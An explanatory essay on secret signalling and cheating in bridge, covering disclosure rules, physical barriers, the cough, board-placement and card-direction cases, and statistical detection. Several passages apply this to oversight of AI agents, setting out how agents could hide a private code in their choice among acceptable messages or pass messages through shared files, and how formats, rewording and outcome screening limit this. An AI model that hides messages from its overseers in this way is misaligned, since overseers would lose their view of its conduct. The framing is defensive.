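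This is a convincing reading of the general duty to disclose. But regulators can also ban methods that a pair has fully explained, and they have a decent reason to do so here, because disclosure is supposed to help opponents decide what to do. In Winkler's short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, the narrator's opponents answer every question truthfully. They tell him that a bid is competitive if the bidder has the spade ace and otherwise invites partner to bid game. He still doesn't know which meaning applies, and he shouts "Which is it?" until the director has him thrown out.

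A better objection to the ban is that ordinary bridge is full of encrypted messages. In *A Strange Laws & Theory Problem Encrypted by Inference, Not Intended* (2012), a tournament director points out that a common reply showing "0 or 3 aces" is encrypted, because a partner with two aces knows which it is. Outlawing all such bids would cause chaos. The WBF and ACBL bans cover only the play of the cards, and Stevenson considered encrypted bidding "certainly legal" in England and Wales in 2010.

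Even among signals, it is hard to separate the encrypted from the ordinary. A player called spaderaise gave an example in the 2012 thread. Spades are trumps, and a defender plays high then low to show an even number of black cards. Under a second rule, the defender plays high then low to show an even number of clubs when holding an even number of spades, but an odd number of clubs when holding an odd number of spades. Most players would call the second rule encrypted but not the first. Yet with any given hand, the defender plays the same cards under both rules, because the total number of black cards is even exactly when the spades and clubs are both even or both odd.

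The ACBL deals with part of the problem by exempting methods in which hidden information changes the subject of a signal but not the order of the cards. If dummy has a long suit headed by the king and no other way to win a trick, the defender without the ace can show length while the defender with the ace signals something else. These signals are legal even though declarer may not know who has the ace. The exemption is a sensible concession to normal play, but it leaves declarer as uninformed as a banned method would.

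### What a regulator can do about rules and messages

Declarer can know from the rule which card the defender would play in each situation, but has to know which situation applies to read the message. Knowing the rule is enough only if the defender's partner has no relevant information that declarer lacks, as in the version of Alice and Bob's problem without cards.

A regulator can require a pair to disclose its rule and later check it against the hand records. If a pair announces an encrypted way of showing length but secretly uses another rule that agrees with it half the time, the chance that ten signals in a row would fit the announced rule is about one in a thousand. A secret key is harder to find. If an official tried 100 independent keys on the same ten signals, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one fitted by luck, so the official would need more deals to be sure.

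This is awkward for the ban, since a pair that admits to encryption is easier to check than one that hides it. For instance, a pair might claim to play its small cards at random, which would look much the same as encryption to declarer. The WBF partly closes this loophole by requiring pairs to have agreements about what their signals mean.

Regulators have less power over the message. They can't make the defenders reveal it during the deal without making them reveal who has the king. They can ban the method or accept that declarer can't read the signal until the key comes out in the play. An official who sees all four hands afterwards can read every signal. Someone overseeing AI agents could read their messages afterwards in the same way by keeping each agent's private inputs, but if language models used a private code, the overseer would still have to discover its rule.

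Keys that come from outside the deal are easier to regulate. In the 2010 thread on bidding, one player suggested using the number of tricks the partnership had won so far that session. Another, iviehoff, answered, "That's not encryption, it's non-disclosure." The first player objected that the number isn't an agreement, so the Laws might not require the pair to reveal it. If they don't, a regulator could add the requirement, because the number reveals nothing about the pair's cards.

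## Screens, bidding boxes and online play as barriers to secret signals

Encrypted signals use the cards that defenders have to play anyway. In the best-known bridge scandals, players allegedly used side channels instead, such as foot movements or coughs. Bridge authorities have spent half a century closing such channels one at a time, with only partial success, because partners could usually still signal in some other way and some barriers gave them new objects to signal with.

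### Bidding boxes and screens

Players used to speak their calls, so they could say "two hearts" confidently or doubtfully. Bidding boxes, which spread in the 1960s and 70s, prevented this. Each player has a box of printed cards covering every possible call and silently puts the chosen card on the table, so "two hearts" looks the same whatever the player thinks of the hand.

Players using bidding boxes still decide exactly where to put each card. In 2015, analysts accused a leading Polish pair, Cezary Balicki and Adam Żmudziński, of leaving wide or narrow gaps between their bidding cards to show how strong their hands were. In February 2017, the European Bridge League's disciplinary commission ruled that the evidence did not sustain a conviction for prearranged signalling. The commission called the placements unusual, but the league had not shown that they correlated with the strength of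 the hands. The commission found a breach of the event's regulations but imposed no sanction. That June, after a video had drawn attention to other gestures, the Polish federation's disciplinary committee acknowledged as an "undisputed fact" that the pair had illegally transmitted information during the play. It didn't punish them because the time limit had passed. The gaps between bidding cards are therefore a possible channel, but nobody has proved that this pair used it.

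Bidding boxes also did not stop partners from seeing each other. At the 1965 world championship in Buenos Aires, a World Bridge Federation committee found the British players Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro guilty of signalling how many hearts they held, allegedly with their fingers. An inquiry by the British Bridge League later found the case not proven to the required standard.

Screens, which arrived in 1975, stand diagonally across the table so that each player can see one opponent but not their partner. In the modern form, the two players on one side put their bidding cards on a tray and slide it under the screen to the other two. Players can still notice a long pause from the far side, though they may not know whether their partner or the opponent sitting there was thinking.

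The first screens left the space under the table open, so players could still touch feet. At the 1975 world championship, the Italian players Facchini and Zucchelli were accused of tapping each other's feet. The committee could not match the foot movements to the bidding or play, and the federation rejected the cheating charge. It still reprimanded the pair for improper conduct, because Facchini had moved his feet unnaturally and touched his partner's. Eric Milnes, writing in *Bridge Magazine*, asked what the reprimand was for if the pair hadn't cheated. Organisers have since added a barrier under the table.

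### Coughs and the placement of the board

Screens and bidding boxes do not block sound. At the 2013 world seniors' championship in Bali, the American player Eddie Wold noticed that two German opponents, Michael Elinescu and Entscho Wladow, coughed at the start of the auction and of the play, and he wrote down when they did it. His captain, Donna Compton, compared his notes with the deals and worked out what the coughs seemed to mean. By Compton's account, officials at a later tournament logged the pair's coughs on 19 deals, and all 19 matched the code she had worked out.

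The later test is much better evidence than the original match, because Compton had chosen the code to fit the earlier deals. If innocent coughs had an even chance of fitting the code on each new deal, they would fit all 19 about once in 500,000 tries.

The Independent reported that investigators also used a computer to analyse a video of the final. In March 2014 the federation's Disciplinary Commission found the two players guilty of cheating by exchanging unauthorised information through coughs during that match, according to CSB News' *Disciplinary Matters Ruling of the WBF Appeal Tribunal* (2014). An appeal tribunal upheld the bans in July. Harris (2017), the federation's general counsel, wrote in *Disciplinary Matters* that the players took no part in either hearing. In November 2017 a German appeal court ruled that the federation could not impose sanctions on them as individuals. Harris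 reported that the court did not consider whether they had cheated and refused to annul the loss of their world title.

The next scandal involved a task that screens had created, which was taking the board off the bidding tray and putting it down. The board is a flat holder with four pockets that carries a deal from table to table, and it travels on the tray when a screen is in use. In August 2015 the Norwegian player Boye Brogeland publicly accused two former teammates, Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz of Israel, of cheating. He had studied the records after losing a match to their team by 1 IMP. A month later Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish international, suggested, based on videos of the 2014 European championships, that the pair were showing strength in a particular suit by where they put the board.

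Fisher and Schwartz denied cheating. The European Bridge League banned them in May 2016. In July, the American Contract Bridge League's ethics committee unanimously found them guilty of collusive cheating and of giving the league false information about earlier disciplinary convictions. In August, an Israeli ethics committee unanimously found them guilty of signalling by where they placed the board.

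The German and Israeli findings show that a pair can get information past all the barriers at once. The evidence from these cases doesn't show that a single group of cheats moved from voice to fingers to feet to coughs as each channel closed. Coughing works just as well without a screen, and earlier cheats may have coughed unnoticed.

### Making everyone handle the cards in the same way

The 2017 Laws instead standardised whatever players still had to do by hand. According to the WBF's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019), the board must stay in its proper position from the time the players take out their cards until the end of play. The stated purpose is to prevent mix-ups between hands, but the rule also stops players choosing where the board goes. The backs of the cards must be symmetrical, because a card with a single logo looks different when turned upside down. Card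 direction was the alleged code in another case from 2015. Players must also shuffle their cards before returning them to the board, so that the next table can't learn anything from the order.

This is a better answer to Milnes than the federation had in 1975. If the rules say where the board goes, an official can penalise a player who moves it without working out what the move meant. The approach doesn't work for things nobody can standardise, such as coughing, and it covers only the tasks officials have thought of. In 1979, for example, two American players, Steve Sion and Alan Cokin, confessed to signalling by how they put down their pencils after writing the contract.

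### What online play closed and what it opened

In online bridge, the computer displays each call and card in the same form, so only timing can vary at the virtual table. But nobody can see what the players are doing at home, and partners may be on the telephone to each other, which lets them convey far more information than a cough would. *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* (Yan, 2010) points out that two defenders who have told each other their hands know the position of all 52 cards as soon as dummy appears.

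Many players moved online when the pandemic closed clubs in 2020. About 80,000 members of the American league have played online since then, according to *District 11 ACBL Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025). Some players cheated alone, and several leading players later admitted to "self-kibitzing", which means watching the game through a second connection that shows all four hands. Zeckhauser, an economist and expert player, wrote in *Cheating Detection* that most high-level online events had prevented this by September 2021, leaving collusion between partners as the main worry.

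Sarah Bell chaired the English Bridge Union's team that investigated online cheating. In a column for the online bridge site BBO, she suggested that many people cheated because they felt online bridge "didn't really count". If so, we can't infer from the online cases how common cheating is at a physical table.

### Looking for results that are too good

Officials who can't watch the channel can still examine how players used the information. This also helps against cheats who keep changing their code. The forum post *Detecting Cheating at Bridge* summarises Nicolas Hammond's argument that code-breaking isn't enough to catch these cheats, and that investigators should test whether a pair guesses right too often.

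Yan's version examines one decision at a time. A program lists the actions that make sense given the player's own cards and the auction. It then makes a second list for a player who can also see partner's cards. An action that appears only on the second list is suspicious.

In one online session, West opened one heart, North doubled to ask for partner's best suit, and East raised to two hearts. South held five good diamonds and only three spades, so the sensible bid was three diamonds. South instead bid two spades, and North turned out to have six spades. Yan treats doubles of the opponents' final contract similarly. Defenders need 8 − *n* tricks to beat a contract at level *n*, so they need four to beat four spades. A double of four spades is suspicious if the doubler can count only two tricks from their own hand and the auction, but the two defenders' hands together have four.

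Yan outlined this method but reported no error rates for it. A single suspicious bid might come from luck, a misclick or an unusually imaginative player, so investigators need many decisions before they can conclude anything.

The American Contract Bridge League has used a program called EDGAR since February 2024 to add up that kind of evidence. It consists of "detectors", each covering a group of similar decisions. The EDGAR Association (2023), which develops the program, describes one that covers leads of a low card from a suit headed by the king. These leads tend to work well if partner has the ace or queen and badly otherwise, so a player whose partner nearly always has one of those cards when they make this lead is probably not guessing.

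Opening leads suit this purpose because the leader must choose before seeing dummy, and the best choice often depends on partner's cards. The EDGAR Association's *Opening Lead Advice for Beginners & EDGAR's Kit-O-Matic* explains the main test through a story about LeBot, a simple program that chooses a lead using only the player's own hand and the auction. The story's hero then rates LeBot's lead and the human's by how well each fits partner's cards. The lead with the better rating wins, and ties don't count.

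| Human players | LeBot's win rate against individuals |
|---|---|
| Novices, however few deals they played | 0% to 80% |
| Novices with at least 500 deals | 29% to 67% |
| Novices with over 5,000 deals | 40% to 57% |
| Top experts with over 5,000 deals | 37% to 46% |
| A known cheat with over 7,000 deals | 11% |

The player at 0% chose a different lead from LeBot only once. The known cheat stands out because the gap from the experts is very wide and the sample is large.

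### Small samples, uneven skill and selected suspects

Some strange leads, such as a low card from ace-queen, give especially clear evidence, but they are rare, and a small sample can't rule out luck. The association's developers, whose work ACBL District 11 summarises, found that such leads fail to find a useful card with partner about 52% of the time, whatever the player's ability. An innocent player who makes ten of these leads has about a 4% chance of two failures or fewer, so among 80,000 such players, about 3,400 would look that lucky. If each made 40 leads, the chance of eight failures or fewer would be about 1 in 30,000, and only two or three of the 80,000 players would have such a result.

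The weakest players make a strange lead about once in every 40 opening leads, and the strongest about once in 1,700. A player makes the opening lead on roughly a quarter of deals, so collecting 40 strange leads would take about 6,400 deals for a weak player and 270,000 for a top player. EDGAR therefore has to combine many detectors and relies mostly on ordinary decisions.

Good players also guess well, so skill can be mistaken for cheating. Yan notes that the American league's masterpoints, which players accumulate over a career, partly measure how long and how often someone has played. For the English investigations, an expert instead calculated how often honest volunteers found the best lead over tens of thousands of hands, and found that this correlated closely with their grades in the national ranking. EDGAR compares everybody with experts. This protects honest players of every standard,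 but a poor player who cheats and still does no better than an expert will go undetected. Zeckhauser suggests comparing a pair's bidding and defence with their play as declarer, when secret signals can't help because partner's hand is face up. If they bid and defend brilliantly but are ordinary declarers, their success probably doesn't come from skill.

The way suspects are chosen can also mislead investigators. Opponents complain about players who have just done well against them, and in some early online events experts routinely reviewed the top scorers. If investigators then count the same lucky deals as evidence, they will wrongly identify some players as cheats in any large group of honest players. They should test the suspicion on deals other than the ones that raised it, as the officials who logged the German pair's coughs did.

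The share of players that EDGAR flags for cheating depends heavily on how those players were selected. EDGAR classifies players as green, yellow or red, and *EDGAR Update* (Sealy, 2024) defines red as "Cheating beyond a Reasonable Doubt". The ACBL's *July CDR Changes and CBCD Update Summary* (2025) reports that 9.1% of the 4,858 players submitted in November 2024 were red, compared with between 2.0% and 4.2% in the five larger runs before that. Minutes from ACBL District 10 (2025) help to explain the jump, since the November run included four years of complaints by players. In the following period, 1.1% of 39,253 players were red, and nearly all of those red results came from random selection.

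Sealy (2026) reports in *CBCD Update* that the league had requested checks on 80,521 players by 30 June 2026. Of these, 1,183 (about 1.5%) were red, and the checks also found 914 red players among their partners and partners' partners. The league had charged or warned 2,012 people.

It is harder to say how many of them were innocent. In *Letter from ACBL September 2024*, the league's executive director, Jenkins (2024), told members that "EDGAR's accuracy exceeds 99.9%", but didn't say what the figure measured. If it means that one honest player in 1,000 gets a red result, about 79 of the 1,183 would be innocent, or 1 in 15. If it means that one red result in 1,000 is wrong, only about one of them would be innocent. The slides for *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* give a more extreme example, in which a 98% accurate test for a cancer that affects one person in 5,000 produces about 100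 false alarms for every real case.

The EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* explains that an analyst reviews any report that points strongly to collusion, and that the program doesn't calculate a probability of cheating. Players who dispute a charge can go to independent arbitrators. Sealy reports that the arbitrators found six players responsible and two not responsible between February and July 2026. We can't use these cases to estimate how often other players were wrongly charged, because filing for arbitration cost $900 and most players accepted a warning or a standard penalty.

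The evidence that arbitrators see also has a weakness. According to ACBL District 11, as of December 2024 the league was presenting dozens of incriminating deals picked by an official, rather than EDGAR's statistics. An honest player could also have dozens of damning-looking deals among several thousand, so arbitrators need to know how often the player guessed wrong. Bell's team had several analysts separately read hundreds of hands per case before comparing conclusions. Bell would also mix in anonymous hands from players whom nobody suspects, to show how often analysts see cheating where there is none.

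Investigators also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. Zeckhauser wants screening methods to be secret so that cheats can't evade them, and Yan expects skilled cheats to adapt to any published method. But players can't challenge a test they know nothing about. The EDGAR Association compromises by explaining its detectors in general terms.

### Restricting what AI agents can send each other

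A fixed message format is the closest equivalent to a bidding box for AI agents. Suppose two scheduling agents can send each other only a time slot number from 1 to 16. Each message carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whereas a paragraph of English can carry hundreds. The overseer can also list every possible message, as a bridge official can list every call.

A private code could still fit into this format, because an agent often has several acceptable messages to choose from. If four slots would suit equally well, its choice among them can pass 2 bits without making the scheduling any worse. Ten such messages could carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one item from about a million. Limiting bandwidth to, say, three messages per meeting would cut this to 6 bits. A rule like the one about the board would do more. If the agents always had to name the earliest of the equally good slots, they would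 have no free choice left, and the overseer could check their calendars afterwards for compliance.

A fixed message format prevents agents from saying anything its designer didn't foresee. An agent may know that Tuesday only works if a delivery arrives on time, but have no way to say so. A tight limit on messages also makes misunderstandings harder to sort out. These restrictions may be acceptable for booking meetings, but two agents negotiating a contract or fixing a program together would lose most of what makes them useful.

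Having another program reword each message before delivery restricts agents less. They can still discuss anything, but the recipient never sees the sender's choice of words. This would probably have defeated the code in Denamganaï's simulated market, which depended on an incidental feature of one seller's remarks. It can't remove a code that depends on meaning, such as which of several true facts the sender mentions, because the rewriter is supposed to preserve the meaning. Rewording also adds delay and mistakes, and is unsuitable for text that must stay exact, like a legal clause or a line of code. If the rewriter is a copy of the model that wrote the message, it may use similar phrasing and put the signal back.

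None of these barriers helps if the agents can communicate outside them, as online bridge partners can by telephone. A folder that both agents can edit would be enough. Agents often need shared files to do their work, so removing access may hamper that work more than any restriction on messages would. Screening the agents' results would still work, and it wouldn't take years to collect enough data as it does in bridge, because an overseer can run copies of an agent through the same situation thousands of times, with and without access to its partner.

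## The Fantoni–Nunes case: strong statistics without a proven code

Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes were the world's two top-ranked bridge players when other leading players accused them of cheating in September 2015. The European Bridge League banned them the following year for signalling through the direction in which they placed their cards. On appeal, a three-member panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport set the bans aside by a majority in *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League (EBL)* (2018). The majority held that the league had not proved the alleged code, but did not declare the players innocent.

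The league lost even though the odds against coincidence were hundreds of millions of trillions to one. The case shows that statistics can provide strong evidence of a private code, but that a tribunal may still want other evidence before it punishes anyone.

### How the accusation arose

The pair played for Monaco at the 2014 European Championships, and videos of many matches were online. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched some of them and thought that the two players placed their opening leads unnaturally, some vertically on the table and others horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the leader held an ace, king or queen in that suit that partner couldn't see, and that a horizontal card meant the leader didn't. Partner could use this information when deciding whether to lead the suit again.

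According to the league, Mevius noticed the two directions in the match against Russia and worked out their meaning from the matches against Poland, the Netherlands and England. She then checked her idea on the matches against Norway and Sweden, and again on the match against Poland.

The website Bridge Winners published the accusation. According to its statement, reproduced by the bridge news site Neapolitan Club, Mevius had taken her theory to Boye Brogeland, who enlisted other experts to test it, including the American professional Kit Woolsey. Without knowing which matches Mevius had used, Woolsey examined ten of Monaco's 13 and added a clause to the code. When there were trumps, a vertical card could also be a singleton, the leader's only card in a suit, as long as that suit wasn't trumps. The expanded code correctly predicted the direction of 82 out of 85 leads.

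The league's investigators first sent the players a list of 323 cards, which included cards played by the leader's partner and cards from later tricks. They put the code's accuracy at 97% for leads and 91% overall. After the players denied the accusation, the league consulted three statistical experts, Nicolas Hammond, Greg Lawler and Peter Buchen, and narrowed its case to opening leads. It later said it had done this to reduce the experts' work, because they were volunteers. It also dropped Woolsey's clause, because there were only seven singleton leads and one of them didn't fit.

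### The main table and the urn

Hammond reviewed all 13 matches. Fantoni or Nunes was due to lead on 114 deals, but on one of them everybody passed, and on another Fantoni changed the card's position several times. The remaining 112 leads fell into four groups:

| | Vertical lead | Horizontal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen in the suit | 42 | 3 |
| No unseen ace, king or queen | 5 | 62 |
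| Total | 47 | 65 |

The leader held an unseen honour on 89% of the vertical leads and 5% of the horizontal ones. Four of the eight exceptions to the code were vertical singletons, which can't come with an unseen honour. Hammond could have left these out, but counted them as exceptions, which favoured the players.

To find the chance of such a table arising by luck, Hammond imagined an urn with 112 balls. The 45 blue balls stand for leads with an unseen honour and the 67 red ones for leads without. Someone now draws 47 balls blindly, to stand for the vertical leads. On average about 19 of them would be blue. The chance that 42 are blue and five are red is

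C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) / C(112, 47) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰. Adding the chance of an even better fit changes it by less than 1%.

The award also describes the urn as holding 47 blue balls and 65 red ones. Those are the numbers of vertical and horizontal leads, so this version looks like a mistake. It would give odds of about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁸, not the figure Hammond reported. The difference doesn't affect anyone's argument.

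Miguel Angel Canela, an expert for the players, criticised Buchen for assuming that an innocent player would place a card vertically half the time. The urn calculation avoids that assumption by taking the number of vertical cards as given. It therefore allows for a player who puts down most cards vertically out of habit, with or without an honour.

### Testing the code on other matches

Canela's more serious objection was that the league had tested the code on the matches that suggested it. As he put it, "Data always confirm hypotheses that have been extracted from the same data." The officials who logged the German pair's coughs had avoided this problem by using new deals. The league's own Disciplinary Committee accepted the objection and considered only the seven matches that Mevius had not used.

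Those matches contained 63 opening leads. The league excluded three singletons and one card that had changed position several times, which left 59:

| | Vertical lead | Horizontal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen in the suit | 27 | 0 |
| No unseen ace, king or queen | 0 | 32 |

If direction had nothing to do with honours, every set of 27 leads out of the 59 would have been equally likely to be the vertical ones. Only one such set exactly matches the leads with an honour, so the chance of a perfect fit is 1 in C(59, 27), or about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶.

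These matches weren't entirely new data, since Woolsey had already examined four of them, against Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland and Romania. This probably matters little, because the rule about honours came from Mevius and the test excluded the singletons that Woolsey's clause covered. To avoid the overlap, the test could be limited to the matches against Germany, Ireland and Israel, which had 29 leads. If 27 of those were usable and 12 of the 27 were vertical, the chance of a perfect fit would be about 1 in 17 million.

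The league also offered 20 leads from the 2013 Bermuda Bowl, the world team championship, and 19 of them fitted the code. The arbitrators watched the videos and found them so poor that it was hard to see which way the cards lay. The majority rejected the fresh-data calculations as a whole, but its specific criticisms seem to concern the Bermuda Bowl data, and the result from the seven European matches doesn't depend on that data.

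### Searching through many possible codes

Anyone who tries enough codes on the same leads will find one that fits. To show this, the defence gave Canela a rival code, in which Nunes would place the card vertically if the suit contained an ace and a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or if he was leading a singleton. Canela argued that a code like this could fit the data about as well as the league's.

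Lawler had already accounted for this problem. He assumed that an innocent lead might have up to a 60% chance of fitting the code by luck, which put the chance of 82 fits out of 85 below 10⁻¹⁴. If people had considered several codes, the chance that at least one would fit this well is at most that figure multiplied by the number of codes. Lawler allowed for a million codes and still got a chance below 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

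A million is generous for simple codes like the one Mevius proposed, but perhaps not for codes with four clauses. There are about 4 million ways to choose four features of a hand from a list of 100. Allowing for all of these would raise Lawler's limit to 1 in 25 million, and allowing for clauses that combine features, such as "an ace and a four", would raise it further.

The league replied that the rival codes Canela proposed gave partner no useful information and worked differently depending on which player led. This is reasonable, though it relies on a judgement about what is useful in bridge. A statistician can avoid that judgement by fixing each code in advance and testing it on other matches. A rule built to fit old leads will normally do badly on new ones. The league's rule had eight exceptions in the full set but none in the 59 new leads, although excluding singletons helped.

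### Diagonal cards

Hammond admitted that some cards lay diagonally and that he had assigned them to whichever direction was closer. He also knew the alleged code when he did this, so he could have favoured it without meaning to.

The players' expert Carlo Colombo measured the angles with a computer program, and the league accepted his figures. He and Hammond disagreed on the direction of only one card. Of 113 cards, 57 lay within 20 degrees of horizontal and 41 within 20 degrees of vertical. None of the other 15 lay between 40 and 50 degrees, where horizontal and vertical would have been hardest to tell apart. This is good evidence that Hammond's labels weren't biased.

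The league repeated its calculation without the diagonal cards. Even when it kept only cards within 10 degrees of horizontal or vertical, it got odds of about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. The majority objected that this version used only 69 of the 104 leads, and that leaving out cards that don't fit the code can only raise its apparent accuracy. Another of the players' experts had pointed out that an investigator who excluded 322 of 323 cards could claim 100% accuracy from the one remaining.

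The league excluded cards because of their angle, whatever the leader held, and that doesn't favour the code. The complaint would be fair if the league had excluded cards for contradicting the code.

The majority wanted to count the 15 diagonal cards as failures. Ten were closer to horizontal and five were closer to vertical. If we assume that all 15 originally fitted the code and switch each one to the direction that contradicts it, the full set has 23 exceptions in 112 leads, and the urn calculation gives odds of about 1 in 4 billion. With Lawler's allowance for a million codes, the odds would be about 1 in 4,000. The diagonal cards can therefore weaken the original evidence a lot, but only under an assumption that is extremely unfavorable to the code.

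### The chance of innocence

Marjolaine Viret, who gave evidence for the players, accused the league's experts of committing the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent for the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. The two possible readings of the American league's 99.9% accuracy figure for EDGAR differ in the same way.

To get the chance of guilt, we also need to know how plausible guilt was beforehand and how likely guilty players are to produce such evidence. Bayes' rule combines these:

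odds of signalling after the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if signalling ÷ chance of the evidence if not).

Suppose that one top pair in 1,000 uses a code like this, and that such a pair gets the direction wrong on 5% of its leads. It would have about a 5% chance of getting all 59 fresh leads right. Dividing this by 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶ and multiplying by the initial odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of more than 2 trillion to 1 in favour of signalling. Viret was right about the logic, but correcting the mistake makes no practical difference when the numbers are this extreme.

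This answer is incomplete because it considers only signalling and pure chance. The investigators might have recorded the cards wrongly, or the players might have had some innocent habit that coincided with holding an honour. Each of these is far more likely than 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶, and an even smaller probability of pure chance wouldn't rule them out. Viret was therefore also right that the arbitrators, not the statisticians, had to decide whether the players had cheated.

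Colombo's measurements make recording errors an unlikely explanation. An innocent habit is harder to exclude, but both players showed the same pattern, and the league pointed out that neither had offered another explanation. It argued that they should have to give one, since the league could hardly get direct proof of a secret code without a confession. The majority dismissed this argument because it didn't accept that the league had ruled out random placement.

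### Why the majority was not satisfied

The league had charged the pair with breaking Law 73B2 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, which treats it as the most serious offence of all when partners pass each other information by a prearranged method that the Laws don't allow. The panel concluded that the league had to prove both that the players had arranged a method and that they had used it. The majority thought the main thing to establish was that the method existed.

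Both sides accepted that the panel had to be "comfortably satisfied" of this. In sports arbitration, this standard lies between the civil balance of probabilities and criminal proof beyond reasonable doubt. It rises with the seriousness of the charge, so the panel wanted a high level of certainty.

The majority thought the alleged code contained too many inconsistencies. A player who put a card down diagonally, or in the wrong direction, would have misled partner. But a signal with some mistakes can still be useful. If partner knew nothing else about the suit, a vertical card would raise the chance of an unseen honour from 40% to 89%, and a horizontal one would reduce it to 5%. The league suggested that the pair might have made some mistakes deliberately to avoid detection. This was a poor argument, because an investigator who treats exceptions as deliberate can dismiss any evidence against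 a code.

The majority's reasoning was stronger on how the players used the supposed information. The defence listed 40 hands in which the signal would have been pointless and nine in which the players acted against it. Its bridge expert, Carlos Fernández Sanchiz, had studied more than 50 hands. He said that in five of them, even a middling player who knew what the code conveyed would have played differently from the pair. The league's expert, Bas Drijver, had called the code "the best Code ever" but had reviewed only eight to ten hands. When asked about hands that did not seem to fit the code, he could only guess at the reasons.

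The pointless signals are weak evidence for the defence, because a player who signals by habit will sometimes do so when the information is useless. The hands in which partner apparently ignored the signal are better evidence, because the offence requires an exchange of information and the league's statistics covered only the sender. The league could have examined whether partner led the suit again more often after a vertical card, allowing for what partner could already see. That would have been stronger evidence than a few disputed hands chosen by either side.

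The pair's legal lead system, Slavinsky leads, treated the jack as a high honour, while the alleged code did not. The majority of the panel therefore thought that the two methods would contradict each other when the leader had a jack. Drijver had no answer to this and said he wasn't an expert on Slavinsky leads. But the two signals could complement each other. If the legal lead suggested an honour and the direction of the card denied an ace, king or queen, partner could work out that the honour was the jack.

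Finally, Lawler told the panel that the experts might know only part of the code. Buchen agreed that they didn't have the whole story, since the original observations had gone beyond opening leads. The majority inferred a significant risk that the code didn't exist or that the true code was completely different. The first inference is weak, because decoding part of a message gives good reason to think that there is one. But if the true code was different, upholding the charge would have been unfair to the players, who could defend themselves only against the code it described.

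The majority said its finding "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing". It acknowledged that such codes are hard to prove and said that more consistent and reliable data might lead to a different result in another case.

### Proving dependence and proving a convention

The league's best statistics established that the direction of the leader's card depended on the leader's hidden honours, and the 59 fresh leads show this about as clearly as any data could. This finding is narrower than proof of a convention, and an investigator can demonstrate it without knowing every rule of the code, or whether the players also used coughs or gaps between bidding cards.

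The majority wanted to know what each direction meant, how the convention fitted with the pair's legal methods and why it was worth using. The league was partly responsible for this demand. It had accused the players of using one specific code on all opening leads and told the panel how valuable that code was, so every exception and every pointless signal counted against its case. A more modest charge, that the players had prearranged some way of showing honours through the direction of their leads, would have fitted the evidence better. The majority also distrusted the data, so it might have rejected that charge too.

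Its reasoning gives too little weight to the fresh matches. Exceptions, diagonal cards and gaps in the experts' knowledge are reasons to doubt the details of a code, but they don't explain why 59 out of 59 leads fit a rule that Mevius worked out from other matches. Still, dependence alone doesn't prove that two people agreed on anything, and a tribunal that can end careers should be reluctant to infer an agreement from it.

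If AI agents had to follow a fixed rule for choosing among equally good messages, like the one for time slots, a choice that depended on what the agent knew would itself be a breach. In ordinary language, an agent's wording naturally varies with what it knows, so finding such dependence would justify an investigation but not a conclusion that the agents were colluding.

### Other decisions

Three bridge organisations ruled against the pair in 2016, and two of those rulings no longer stand:

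| Organisation | Decision in 2016 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Bridge Federation | Three-year ban for each player | Its appeal tribunal lifted the bans in July 2018 |
| European Bridge League | Five-year ban for each player and a lifetime ban as a pair | The Court of Arbitration for Sport set the decision aside in January 2018 |
| American Contract Bridge League | Expulsion for collusive cheating | Its appeals committee upheld the expulsion in December 2016 |

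The Italian tribunal viewed the evidence in almost the opposite way to the CAS majority. The Neapolitan Club's *Fantunes FIGB Sentence* reports that the tribunal found that 121 of 127 leads matched the code and that this could not be accidental. The tribunal also held that such a signal is forbidden even if the players gain nothing from it, so it did not need to consider how useful the code was. An Italian appeal court confirmed the bans in June 2016. After the CAS award, however, the federation's appeal tribunal acquitted the players "for lack of evidence", as the Neapolitan Club reported. The players had promised not to play together again but said this was not an admission of wrongdoing.

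The American league's Ethical Oversight Committee found unanimously that "overwhelming evidence" established collusive cheating, according to its report on the Neapolitan Club site. The European league cited this decision in Lausanne to support the code it had alleged. But the CAS majority noted that the American case rested on a different and more complex code that combined noises with the spacing of bidding cards, and concluded that the accusations against the pair varied considerably.

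The European league decided not to appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal. In a message republished by the Neapolitan Club (2018), its president, Yves Aubry, explained that the grounds for appeal were very limited and that even a successful appeal would send the case back to the same panel. He said the panel had voted 2 to 1, and concluded that claims against cheats could no longer rest on statistics alone. His conclusion goes further than the award, in which the majority found these particular statistics unreliable but did not rule that statistics alone could not be enough.

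### The 2021 boycott

In August 2021, Italy included Fantoni, without Nunes, in its team for an online European qualifying event. Italy's first six opponents, Scotland, Wales, Slovenia, Lithuania, Ukraine and Latvia, didn't turn up. The Italian federation called this a planned and perhaps coordinated protest, in a statement carried by the Neapolitan Club's *EBL Qualifier* (2021). In the end no team played Italy, and many national federations gave Fantoni's presence as the reason, according to the Neapolitan Club. The Italian federation protested and asked the European league to cancel the competition.

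The other teams were in effect applying their own standard of proof, without a hearing and with no way for Fantoni to appeal. The European Bridge League responded in *Eligibility & Disciplinary Matters* (2022) that players and federations must not choose whom they play against. In return, the national federations agreed to keep the most controversial players out of their teams for some time after their sanctions ended. These included players convicted of collusive cheating by "an official bridge court".

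The league said it still had to define this category more precisely. The current wording doesn't settle what happens to someone whose conviction one body has set aside and another has upheld.

### Evidence rules since the case

The European Bridge League's new disciplinary rules took effect in October 2017, three months before the league lost the case. Article 8.10 of its *Disciplinary Code* keeps the standard of comfortable satisfaction, based on "clear and convincing evidence". It expressly admits circumstantial evidence and allows the league to prove facts by "any reliable means". The rules permit a case based on statistics but don't specify how strong the statistics must be.

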